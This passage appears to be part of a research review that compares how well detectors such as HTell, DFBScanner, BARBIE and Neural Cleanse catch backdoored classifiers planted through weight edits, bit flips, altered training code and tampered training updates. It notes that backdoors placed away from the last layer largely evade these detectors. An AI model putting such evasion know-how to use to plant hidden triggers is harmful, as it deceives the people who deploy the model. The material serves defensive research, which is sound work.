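| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 17 of 40 | 2 of 64 |

HTell and DFBScanner raised no false alarms in the tests on edited models, while BARBIE wrongly flagged 29 of the 64 clean models in the test of direct edits. For that test, the researchers kept the HTell thresholds they had set using other attacks, so its perfect score shows transfer from one attack route to another. For bit flips, they set new thresholds using a few extra models.

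Neural Cleanse caught 47% of the backdoored models in HTell's main test. The researchers attribute this low rate to Neural Cleanse's design, which suits small patch triggers better than other kinds. They did not report running it on the edited models.

DQ caught all 32 ResNet models edited with a direct-edit attack but only 1 of the 32 VGG models edited the same way, so its detection rate can depend heavily on the type of network.

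Neither paper gives a separate score for altered training code, but DFBScanner's totals are enough for a rough lower bound. In its larger test on traffic signs, 258 of the 2,580 backdoored models were made by altering the training code, and the detector missed about 41 models altogether. Even if all 41 were among those 258, DFBScanner caught at least 84% of them. It missed too many models on CIFAR-10 for the same calculation to be useful.

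### Which layers the attacker changes

The good results on edited weights may depend on where the attacks make their changes. Bit-flip attacks usually target the last layer, because planting a backdoor there takes the fewest changes, and DFBA changes weights along a path from the first layer to the last. Both therefore alter the last layer, which HTell and DFBScanner examine.

The researchers also trained models on poisoned images while keeping the head (for DFBScanner, the last layer) unchanged from a clean model. HTell then caught only 10.7% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 5.0% of the traffic-sign models, and DFBScanner caught 11.7% and 2.5%. When the researchers moved HTell's random vectors one block earlier in the network, its detection rates recovered to 92.1% and 89.3%. All of these backdoors came from poisoned data, so which layers carried the backdoor affected the two detectors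 far more than whether it was planted through poisoned data or direct edits.

An attacker who holds a middle stage of a pipeline similarly cannot alter the last layers, but the honest participants might still leave a trace there as they adjust to her changes. HTell caught 119 of 120 classifiers built on backdoored image encoders, even though their last layers were added later using the victim's own data. However, those layers learned everything from the backdoored encoder's output, while the last layers in the pipeline attack came from a clean pretrained model and were only briefly fine-tuned.

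### Why edited weights are only a partial stand-in

Weight editing, like gradient tampering, adds no poisoned examples to the victim's dataset. It is much easier to study, because a researcher can edit a model in seconds and does not need a group of participants. However, results for edited models may not apply to tampered updates.

A weight edit is usually the last change to a model before someone tests it, but a tampered update comes in the middle of training, so every later gradient is computed from weights that already include it. Other participants' updates may dilute the attacker's change, and the remaining layers can adapt to it. By the end, an investigator may be unable to clearly separate the attacker's contribution from everyone else's.

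In the attacks that Ersoy and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues studied, the attacker also obtained her changes differently, by training on triggered examples on her own machine. The resulting weights may therefore have more in common with a fine-tuned backdoor than with one from BadEdit or DFBA. As noted with the formal results, an attacker can even send exactly the gradients that poisoned data would have produced. She could also send gradients that no training example would produce, and the resulting model might be closer to an edited one.
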